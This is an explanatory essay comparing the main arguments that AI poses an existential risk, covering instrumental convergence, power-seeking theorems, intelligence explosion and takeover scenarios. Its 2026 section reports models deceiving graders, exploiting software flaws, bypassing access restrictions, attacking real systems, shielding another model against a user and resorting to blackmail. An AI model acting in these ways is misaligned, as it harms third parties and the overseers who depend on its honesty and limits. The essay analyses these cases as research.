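# Is there a canonical argument that AI poses an existential risk?

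## The argument as Bostrom, Ngo, Carlsmith and Grace state it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Leading AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have voiced this concern. Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that it has also reached an international summit and a state legislature. People who share the concern give different reasons for it. The philosopher David Chalmers has asked for a canonical source, a single statement that believers accept as their reason and critics can target. Four well-known texts are candidates: Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential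 Risk?* (2021) and Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) ("x-risk" is short for existential risk).

Some terms recur in all of them. Disempowerment is a condition in which humanity can no longer determine its own future, whether or not people survive. A system is goal-directed if it acts so as to bring about particular outcomes across varied circumstances, and how strongly it must do so is part of the dispute. The extreme case is a utility maximiser, which always does what it expects to score highest on one fixed ranking of outcomes. A misaligned system has goals, or behaviour arising from its goals, that its designers did not intend or people would not want. Thorstad notes that Ngo has applied the term to goals and Carlsmith to behaviour. In either sense, misalignment differs from an ordinary breakdown because a capable system with the wrong goals might be trying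 to spread, whereas nuclear contamination, as Carlsmith observes, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

The oldest of the four, by the philosopher Bostrom, is about superintelligence, an intellect far more capable than humans in virtually every cognitive task. Carlsmith summarises the physical part of the case that superintelligence is possible. Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while computer chips run at around two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. A supercomputer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. The rest of the argument consists of three claims.

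The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine would therefore not become benevolent just by becoming more intelligent. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that tries to lose at chess, which would have no reason to start trying to win if it became more intelligent. But the thesis is only about what is possible in principle, so it leaves open which goals AI systems will actually have. Carlsmith credits Chalmers with the point that intelligence and particular goals might still be strongly correlated in practice.

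The next claim is instrumental convergence, the idea that survival, power, resources and self-improvement are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad quotes Bostrom's wording from a 2012 paper and finds two claims in it. The first is that such means would raise the chance of reaching many different goals, and the second is that many agents would in fact pursue them. Bostrom infers the second from the first.

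The next step in the argument is how an AI system could gain power. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI systems and capability grows rapidly. Bostrom thinks this could put one system so far ahead that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world completely. Nobody could then correct its goals. If those goals give no weight to people, and the system has reasons to take resources that people need, the outcome could easily be extinction. Bostrom treats existential catastrophe as a plausible default outcome of creating superintelligence. People could still change that default, and much of the book is about how.

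Six years later Ngo, who worked on technical AI safety, had grown dissatisfied with the available arguments. The early ones seemed to him less relevant to machine learning, in which developers train a system on data or by reward and do not write its rules by hand. The later ones were scattered and brief. He set out to rebuild the case for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad cognitive ability as opposed to skill at one task. Ngo starts from an analogy. Humans control the world to a greater extent than any other species because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. AIs will eventually do better at those very tasks, and if they do not want to obey, humanity might become "only Earth's second most powerful 'species'". He calls this the second species argument and gives it four premises:

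1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned, aiming at outcomes people would not want and competing with human goals.
4. The development of such AIs would hand them control of humanity's future.

Ngo argues that all this has a "significant chance" of happening unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. He gives his reasons in the closing part of the report. Many training environments reward goal-directedness, he argues, and goals that a system learns in a small setting will sometimes grow in scope when the setting does. He also argues that human desires are complex and that the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate to them. Whether misaligned AIs would gain control depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain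 them, and how well people cooperate, all of which he leaves open.

He also ranks the premises by how confident he is in each, assuming the earlier premises in the argument hold. He is most confident of the first, then of the loss of control, then of misalignment, and least confident that the AIs will be agents with large-scale goals. He worries that his reasoning about AI goals relies too much on the human case.

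Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and says it is probably most similar to Ngo's among existing analyses. He does not base his argument on the species analogy. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate, and that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will steer much of AI's development. He still likes the analogy, though. The wiki of AI Impacts, the research project for which Grace writes, quotes him in 2024 calling it the most succinct argument for AI risk, but "very far from airtight logic".

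His own version concerns what he calls APS systems, for three properties. They have *advanced* capability: they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power today, such as science, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. They *plan*, making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives on the basis of a model of the world. And they are *strategically* aware, which means that their models cover the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. Such a system could work out what would happen if humans tried to turn it off about as well as a human could. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans in this sense but has no strategic awareness, since its model stops at the edge of the board. Carlsmith does not require that an APS system be a utility maximiser, that its goals be simple or constant, or that it be able to modify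 itself. The argument then says that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, in the situations they would meet in use, than to build ones that would and that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some APS systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage.
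5. This power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

The third premise compares the difficulty of building a safe system with the difficulty of building an unsafe one that is still useful and tempting to deploy, which is the kind of system that worries Carlsmith. Safe systems might be hard to build and the premise could still be false, if unsafe systems were equally hard to build or if testing exposed the unsafe ones.

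Grace's version is the shortest, and she wrote it to criticise it. She presents her essay as a list of holes in the argument, which she outlines at the start. She explains in a note that the outline is based on countless conversations among people concerned about AI risk and on various reading. She had not yet gone through other people's written arguments systematically. By superhuman AI she means only systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

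Grace's first premise is that if people build superhuman AI, any given system is likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, and training may produce goal-directed systems unintentionally. According to "coherence arguments", a system with inconsistent preferences is also under some pressure to make them consistent, so a mildly goal-directed system may become strongly goal-directed.

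Her second premise is that the outcomes such systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Useful goals that are not disastrous seem hard to find, because most goals give a reason to control everything and because goals that come close to human values may still lead to almost nothing of value. It also seems easy to choose a goal that is useful for a time but ultimately disastrous. For example, an AI that aimed only to maximise a company's revenue could serve the company well until it had enough influence to harm everyone else. And even if people agreed on acceptable goals, nobody knows how to give a powerful AI any specific goals.

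The third premise is that if most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems could take control of it. They might do so quickly, through exceptional ability or an intelligence explosion, or slowly, by accumulating power and resources, which the more intelligent party can acquire more easily, and either route would be enough.

Russell, a computer scientist, bases his version of the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019) on machines that optimise a fixed objective that people have specified wrongly. In his example, which Thorstad quotes, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every person tumours so it can run its trials.

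### Carlsmith's arithmetic

Grace's premises say "likely" and "probably", and Ngo's say "significant chance". Carlsmith gives numbers. Each is a conditional probability, his degree of belief in a premise supposing that all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true together:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

That is about 5% by 2070. The cumulative probability falls from 65% to 52% after the second premise, 21% after the third, 13.5% after the fourth and 5.4% after the fifth, and the last premise barely changes it. Most of the reduction comes from the premises about the difficulty of alignment and the scaling-up to full disempowerment. Carlsmith assigns each of them 40%, which cuts the cumulative probability by more than half each time.

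He gives different reasons for those two figures. He thinks alignment is a real problem because machine learning selects systems by their measured behaviour and gives developers no direct control over objectives. But he also thinks that developers would have decades to make progress, that testing should expose many faults, and that a system needs a rather specific pattern of incentives to feign good behaviour successfully. On disempowerment, he argues that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less than humanity permanently losing control, and that people might respond effectively before it got that far.

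Carlsmith's remaining figures combine forecasts and judgement. He bases the 65% for feasibility on Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion as of 2021, and invites readers with other forecasts to substitute their own. He gives 80% to strong incentives because many valuable tasks seem to require planning, though he allows that collections of specialised tools might be enough. For high-impact failures he gives 65%, weighing careless developers and weak international coordination against the likelihood that smaller, earlier accidents would make people more cautious.

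Carlsmith himself puts little weight on the total. It ranges from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. Using many premises can also make the product too low, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability. As a check, he compressed the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. But he deliberately kept his numbers consistent between the two versions, so the similar result is not independent evidence. There is also an upward bias, since most of the friends and colleagues he discusses the subject with share his concern. Catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for instance through systems that fall short of the APS definition. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases that involve power-seeking.

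In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. If the first premise were certain and the other figures stayed the same, the product would be 7.9%. Expecting powerful AI sooner can therefore hardly account for the whole revision, and he had probably become more pessimistic about at least one later premise as well.

A condensed version of Carlsmith's report appeared in 2025 as a chapter, "Existential risk from power-seeking AI", in the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism*. The chapter, whose audio edition is titled *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, has the same six premises as the report, each conditional on the ones before. Thorstad, who co-edited the collection, disputes the argument as the chapter states it.

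### What the four share and where they differ

| | Bostrom | Ngo | Carlsmith | Grace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How capable must the AI be? | Far beyond humans in virtually every cognitive task | Much more intelligent than humans | Better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power | Somewhat more capable than the most capable human |
| How goal-directed? | Strongly: it pursues a final goal and the means to it | An autonomous agent with large-scale goals | Plans with an understanding of power; need not be a utility maximiser | "Goal-directed", with the degree left vague |
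| How fast does it improve? | Fast, through an intelligence explosion | Left open; speed affects the danger | Left open; speed raises the danger | Either fast or gradual |
| One system or many? | One | Many interacting AIs | One or many | A set of systems |
| How strong is the conclusion? | Likely, in the sense of a plausible default | Possible: a "significant chance" without a concerted effort | Possible: about 5% by 2070, later more than 10% | Very likely, if most such systems have bad goals |

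Nobody in the table says that catastrophe is certain. Grace's entry is her report of the argument. She herself thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

Every version includes four steps: AI comes to exceed humans in abilities that matter for power, it acts in pursuit of goals, those goals conflict with what people want, and it is able to prevail. In each version, instrumental convergence explains why a goal that isn't hostile could still lead an AI to act against people.

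The versions differ over whether anyone will build the AI systems they describe. Ngo and Carlsmith both predict that people will, and Carlsmith adds a premise about incentives and another about why people would deploy a dangerous system. Grace considers only what would follow if such systems were built. A reader could accept all three of her premises and still think the risk is small because people will never build such systems or will decide not to use them. That reader would disagree with Carlsmith's second or third premise.

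The arguments also differ in what it would take to refute them. Evidence that AI improves gradually, with many systems at comparable levels, would refute Bostrom's account of how a single machine becomes dominant. It would make Carlsmith's argument less alarming but would not refute it. He remarks that humans have disempowered chimpanzees even though no single human rules the world. Carlsmith thinks the human position would be tenuous, however fast AI had improved, if nearly all of the most capable systems were seeking power in unintended ways while driving most of the world's science and economic growth.

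If an argument assumes only a system somewhat better than the best human, rather than a superintelligence, it is easier to believe that people will build the system but harder to believe that it could overpower everyone. Carlsmith admits that his threshold includes systems that might not be very threatening even in combination. His argument therefore depends more on his fifth premise, one of the two he thinks more likely false than true. Grace's low threshold likewise makes her argument depend more on her third premise, and many of her objections are to that premise.

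The arguments also differ in where they claim that the outcome would be bad. Grace's second premise is that the AI's goals would be about as bad as an empty universe. Carlsmith's third and fourth premises require only that AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended, and he leaves to the sixth whether a future under their control would be a disaster. He acknowledges there that someone optimistic about what such systems would do with the future could resist the conclusion. If AI systems turned out to have values close to human ones, Grace's second premise would be false, and much of the damage to Carlsmith's argument would be to his sixth premise. He gives that premise a probability of 95%, but says he hasn't thought about it very much.

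## Why advanced AI might have dangerous goals, and the objections

A system can be very capable without having goals of its own, let alone goals that threaten people. Believers in the risk have to show that advanced AI will be goal-directed, that its goals will be bad, and that it will seek power to an extent that causes a catastrophe. Critics dispute each step. By 2026, the behaviour of real systems provided some evidence.

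### Will advanced AI be goal-directed?

The arguments for expecting advanced AI to be goal-directed appeal to economic value, training and coherence. A system without goals might do nearly all the thinking that a task requires, but a person would still have to decide what to do and ask for each piece of work. A goal-directed system is valuable because it does that planning too. The coherence argument is that a system with conflicting preferences has a reason to make them consistent. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone could keep it trading in a circle indefinitely and charge it a small fee for each swap. A system that made its preferences completely consistent would be a utility maximiser.

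Grace replies that these arguments may support different kinds of goal-directedness. She agrees that utility maximisation is dangerous for many goals, because a maximiser has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage. For example, someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be satisfied by a world of red cubes, but they are in conflict if both are short of energy for their projects. Other systems, which she calls pseudo-agents, can push towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about.

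Strictly, every goal-directed system that could physically exist is a pseudo-agent, since exact utility maximisation takes too much computation. Grace imagines a spectrum from a thermostat to a system that would build a vast mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Humans may not be very far along this spectrum, and she already finds them alarming. But she thinks many useful systems could be less like maximisers than humans are. For example, a robot might tidy a house by following a huge number of rules about which way to move in each room. It wouldn't look for strange new ways to tidy, and no rule would lead it to make itself more coherent.

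Buyers might even prefer such systems. If maximisers are hard to use without disaster, systems somewhat like them will probably cause smaller unwelcome surprises. Employers already tend to favour staff who predictably follow rules. Grace still expects buyers to choose systems with more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

She also doubts that correcting inconsistencies one at a time must make a system coherent. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it prefers oranges to pears but that its other preferences imply the opposite, so it decides to value the two equally. Bananas, oranges and pears are now all equal, but it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, so its preferences are still circular. Ranking apples above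 pears would have fixed this. Grace guesses that useless corrections are rarer than useful ones, but she doesn't know. The argument leaves open how strong the pressure towards coherence is and how much goal-directedness a disaster would take, which are empirical questions.

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers, replied that many of these objections don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument. In their version, a system is goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, whether or not it maximises utility. The danger then depends on how hard the objective is. A pseudo-agent can safely drive a car across town. But a system that reliably did something all of humanity currently can't do, such as preventing every disease, would almost by definition have to find new methods, and many of those would involve acquiring resources or manipulating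 people. Competition also makes objectives harder to achieve, such as winning an election when the other side has a powerful AI too.

Jenner and Treutlein also drop the assumption that the AI is only somewhat more capable than the best human. They argue that people will go on building more capable systems until some are able to disempower humanity, so showing that the early ones couldn't is little comfort. This version can avoid objections that succeed against Grace's outline, but it adds premises that her outline doesn't contain. Its defenders must show that people will keep building more capable systems, and that trial and error, which normally exposes a technology's faults, will fail too soon. Jenner and Treutlein accept that people probably won't build AI they know to be disastrous, and they single out trial and error as a possible crux.

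A related objection is that training produces a bundle of competing habits, each triggered by particular situations, rather than an overall goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, answer that planning is such a flexible way to solve problems that any system worth calling AGI will be capable of it, and that such a system will recognise the value of power. Even habits could be dangerous, since training keeps the ones that work. But they concede that systems which aren't coherent maximisers, or whose goals are limited in time and scope, may be less inclined towards extreme power-seeking, which puts their position closer to Grace's than their conclusion suggests.

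### How bad would the goals be?

People's values differ, and one person might arrive at different values depending on how a long period of reflection went. Grace concludes that an AI's values needn't match anyone's exactly. If the AI's values fell within the human range, a future under that AI might be no worse, from one person's point of view, than a future under other people. She uses *d* for the distance between human values and the values an AI acquires when developers train it to have human-like goals, and the risk depends on whether *d* is small enough.

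Two things could make *d* large. Training uses a finite number of examples, so the system's values will match the intended ones imperfectly. Training might also accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to share the intended values until it is free to act on its own, in which case *d* could be almost any size. If developers avoid that second problem, Grace finds it plausible that *d* is very small, because people also learn many of their values from examples and developers can reduce *d* with more data.

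The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile. An AI whose values left out boredom, for instance, might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace responds with an analogy to computer-generated faces. A face without a nose isn't a normal face either, yet image generators almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget it, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. A system that learns from a lot of data tends to make much smaller errors.

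Jenner and Treutlein accept part of this, because errors in an AI's values are safe if they are small for every outcome. If the value an AI assigns to an outcome never differs from the true value by more than ε, the outcome it rates highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because it can overrate the first by at most ε and underrate the second by at most ε. But Jenner and Treutlein worry about an AI whose values are right almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few cases. If people reward whatever looks good to them, an AI could score well either by improving the world or by tampering with the sensors people use to observe it. An AI that searches harder for high scores is more likely to find these exceptions.

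They think the face analogy fails for the same reason. Producing a typical face is a different task from finding the image that a face detector scores highest, which may not look like a face at all. Other researchers reply that agents don't choose that way. Someone who values friendship, they argue, doesn't look for whatever would most strongly trigger their idea of a friend. The analogy therefore best suits AI that imitates good examples. Developers who want results better than any human has achieved have no examples for a system to imitate, so they have a reason to train it by scoring its results, and the worry about exceptions is harder to dismiss for systems trained that way.

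In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann describe how training might produce bad goals. Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing, and a system that knows how they train it could learn to exploit the mistake while appearing well behaved. It could also learn a goal that matches the reward during training but differs from it in other situations. Thorstad recounts small examples of both problems. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys but also to collect keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful it ignored the chests.

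Thorstad doubts that such failures will grow into catastrophic ones. He argues that many of the examples involve very simple systems, whereas language models show considerable moral understanding. When he put Russell's cancer example to GPT-4o, it listed sensible strategies and did not suggest giving everyone tumours. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment, also agree with Grace. They argue that the number of possible bad goals does not show which goals training will produce. Similar reasoning would lead us to expect neural networks to memorise their training data and fail on anything new, but in practice they generalise well.

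GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that the model knows what people would want, but weaker evidence about what a model would do when a task or a reward conflicted with those wishes. Jenner and Treutlein had already granted that an AI might know it was acting against people's wishes.

Bad goals might also be harmless if they were short-term. For example, a player who cares most about their current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time amassing resources to play better chess later. Grace notes that people rarely have goals a hundred years ahead, so there may be little demand for AI with such goals. Jenner and Treutlein answer that goals spanning a few years are enough to be dangerous if an AI could take over within a year.

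### From useful power to catastrophic power-seeking

Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's wording. Goal Realization is the claim that power would be useful for many goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power. He adds a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many such agents would be likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

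He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want some power, few would do great harm to get it, and very few want to rule the world. The argument for existential risk requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, so its defenders have to explain why AI would lack the scruples that restrain most people.

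Some defenders argue that people will deploy misaligned AI, and that misaligned AI will seek power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that this argument relies on two different standards of misalignment. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be catastrophic, an AI would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that it outweighed disempowerment. He accepts that training will go wrong to some degree, but sees no good argument that it will go that badly wrong.

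Others have looked for a mathematical proof. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between states, each of which carries a reward. They defined the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V\**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *V\**(*s*) is the total reward that the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it acts optimally, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. Roughly, they proved that states with more options have more power, and that for most ways of assigning the rewards it is optimal to keep options open.

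For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one final state, or stay on and choose between two others. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Shutting down is best in two of them, and staying on is best in the other four. If staying on gave the agent a hundred states to choose from, shutting down would be best in only one of every 101 assignments.

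Thorstad objects that an agent can avoid being shut down without disempowering anyone. In this model, power is just the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent might want in order to save the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad also describes the strange remedy of replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. One might answer that an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, but then the number of states no longer indicates what the agent will do, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number.

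His remaining objection is that agents don't get their values at random. He gives the example of valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, more swaps would make him a criminal of some kind. But this doesn't make it likely that he could easily have become a criminal. Likewise, we can learn about a trained system from a count of possible reward functions only if we also have some account of how training affects its values, which Turner's model doesn't include.

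Two papers from 2025, both published before Thorstad's 2026 paper, defend parts of the case. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) answers an earlier version of the critique. He considers utility maximisers with randomly generated goals and measures their power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities over outcomes, that they can bring about. On several definitions of power, such an agent is more likely to choose the more powerful of two positions. But no definition that predicts choices this way can rank every pair of positions by power.

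Suppose an agent faces three possible outcomes and has two options. A "veto" lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. A "boost" lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. An agent that would be happy with all but one outcome (values 1, 1 and 0) does better with the veto, which has an expected value of 1, compared with 4/5 for the boost. An agent that wants only one outcome (values 1, 0 and 0) does better with the boost, which has an expected value of 3/5, compared with 1/2 for the veto. The better option depends on the agent's goals, so the idea of power alone isn't enough to predict which one it will choose.

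Near-absolute power is different, because almost any utility maximiser would want to be able to bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney expects most of them to have reason to seek it unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to give up a great deal. In a world where power is widely spread and risky to seek, he thinks the theory may predict little. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

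In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin doubts that extreme power generally serves a goal better than moderate power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that extreme power does serve open-ended goals better, such as maximising pleasure, as opposed to having fun tonight. They add that disempowering humanity should be easy for a sufficiently superior AI and therefore use few resources. An AI with a better way to achieve its goal could still seek power as well, much as people who know that water matters most for survival also look after their health in other ways.

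These replies make catastrophic power-seeking plausible for an AI that has open-ended goals, few scruples and an easy route to control, but they don't show that training will produce such an AI. Evidence about what training does to real systems is more useful for answering that question than results about random goals.

### Evidence from 2026

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a grader, usually automated, scores its attempts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such training had taught OpenAI's o3 model to seek the grader's approval. Behaviour alone usually can't show this, because the grader normally rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented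 documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The choice was often explicit in the late version's written reasoning. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding tests, though more strongly in some than in others.

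This is good evidence for one of the mechanisms Ngo, Chan and Mindermann describe, because training gave the model a disposition that its developers hadn't intended. It also makes Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o less reassuring, because a model can recognise what its developers want and still act against it. But a model that wants a grader's approval doesn't necessarily want power. Højmark and colleagues warn that in the extreme case a model might try to seize control of the grading itself, though their experiments measured only whose preferences the model followed, in versions that had no safety training.

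Other evidence comes from models acting on real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

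Anthropic had already reported more serious behaviour. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access.

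In the four earlier cases, however, the models worked only on the exercise, and in some cases they tried to stop. Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or to conceal evidence. When it searched about 481 million transcripts, it found no other case as severe. A post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes models pursuing motives of their own in artificial test scenarios, for example by protecting another model against a user's instructions. The post also reports substantial progress on earlier tests in which models had resorted to blackmail.

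In Thorstad's terms, the security incidents are modest examples of Goal Pursuit. The models acquired access because it was useful for a task, and other people were harmed as a result. The incidents fall far short of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since nothing in them resembles an attempt to gain lasting control over people. But this is only limited reassurance, because how a system behaves with no prospect of taking control is little evidence of how it would behave if it had the chance.

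In 2022, Grace described how the world might look if her doubts about goal-directedness were right. In one scenario, people mostly want systems like GPT and DALL-E that turn inputs into outputs, and systems as agentic as humans are a small part of the economy. Demand has developed differently. By 2026, AI companies were deliberately building agents that browse websites, run commands and carry out long tasks. The incidents don't show how much of the economy such agents account for.

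Another of her sketches fits 2026 better. In it, AI systems pursue many different goals, including making Walmart as profitable as possible, but they do so roughly as a person in that job would and show no interest in controlling the universe. The models in the security tests were similarly focused on their exercises. But a conscientious human tester who began to suspect that the target was real would have stopped to check, while some of the models carried on.

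## Whether such AI could take control from people

An AI system with bad goals and no scruples would still have to prevail over several billion people, who start with nearly all the money, weapons and legal authority. Believers in the risk describe two ways this could happen. In Bostrom's account, one system improves so fast that nobody can restrain it. In the other, no system is far ahead, but people have put a great many fast-working systems in charge of much of the economy. Some objections seriously weaken one account but barely affect the other.

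### One system with a sudden lead

In 2018 the written case for an AI catastrophe still consisted mostly of Bostrom's book and essays by Yudkowsky. Ben Garfinkel found much the same story in them, as he explained that year in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good). In that story, a single AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other system or any human. Researchers then give it a simple goal, which it pursues in a way they never intended. In the stock example, a factory owner tells a superintelligent system to maximise paperclip production, and it takes over the world's resources to make paperclips.

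Garfinkel doubted that a single system would make such a jump. He also thought the story had events in the wrong order, because in machine learning, developers usually choose a goal or a source of feedback first, and the system becomes more capable as they train it. Before Grace made the comparison with faces, he had similarly argued that systems had already learned things nobody can specify precisely, so human preferences might not be so hard to learn either.

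He didn't consider these points decisive, but he objected that the published arguments weren't decisive either. He still ranked AI safety well above most other areas people might work in. The point about order is a good one, because developers who train a system gradually have many chances to notice a bad goal. It is less reassuring if the system behaves well only while people can correct it.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence. He disputes that there would then be an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving systems quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, is often too slow for that. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubles every two years.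 Most accounts therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad thinks claims like this need extraordinary evidence, partly because very fast growth often levels off. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

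He also argues that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Computer hardware kept doubling in capacity about every two years, but only because the industry used vastly more labour and money as the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

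The hardware example can also support the other side. Progress continued because research effort grew as the problems got harder, and AI systems that do research would add to that effort. Suppose each doubling of AI capability doubles the research effort. Progress then speeds up if the next doubling needs less than twice the effort of the last, and slows down if it needs more. Thorstad's examples give some reason to expect a slowdown, but they come from fields where researchers could not be copied.

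Grace similarly points out that a feedback loop can be slow. Technology already helps people improve technology, without an explosion. She also questions the argument that, because small differences between apes and humans seem to have brought an enormous gain, a small improvement on the human brain would too. Some of those differences may have mainly helped humans communicate, and AI developers might not find a comparable advance just as their systems reach human level.

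Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give some direct evidence about AI doing AI research in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They report rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but see "a growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the tests with better models, so the result may not stand for long. The result is also compatible with a partial feedback loop, in which AI helps with the parts of building AI that have easily measured results, such as making a program run faster.

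### Many systems with delegated power

The other account, which Holden Karnofsky sets out in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog Cold Takes, doesn't require superintelligence. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky imagines the first system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that its developer could use the computing power that went into training it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

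That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population and over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one. Karnofsky compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call this kind of danger "supernumerosity" in *AI Survival Stories*.

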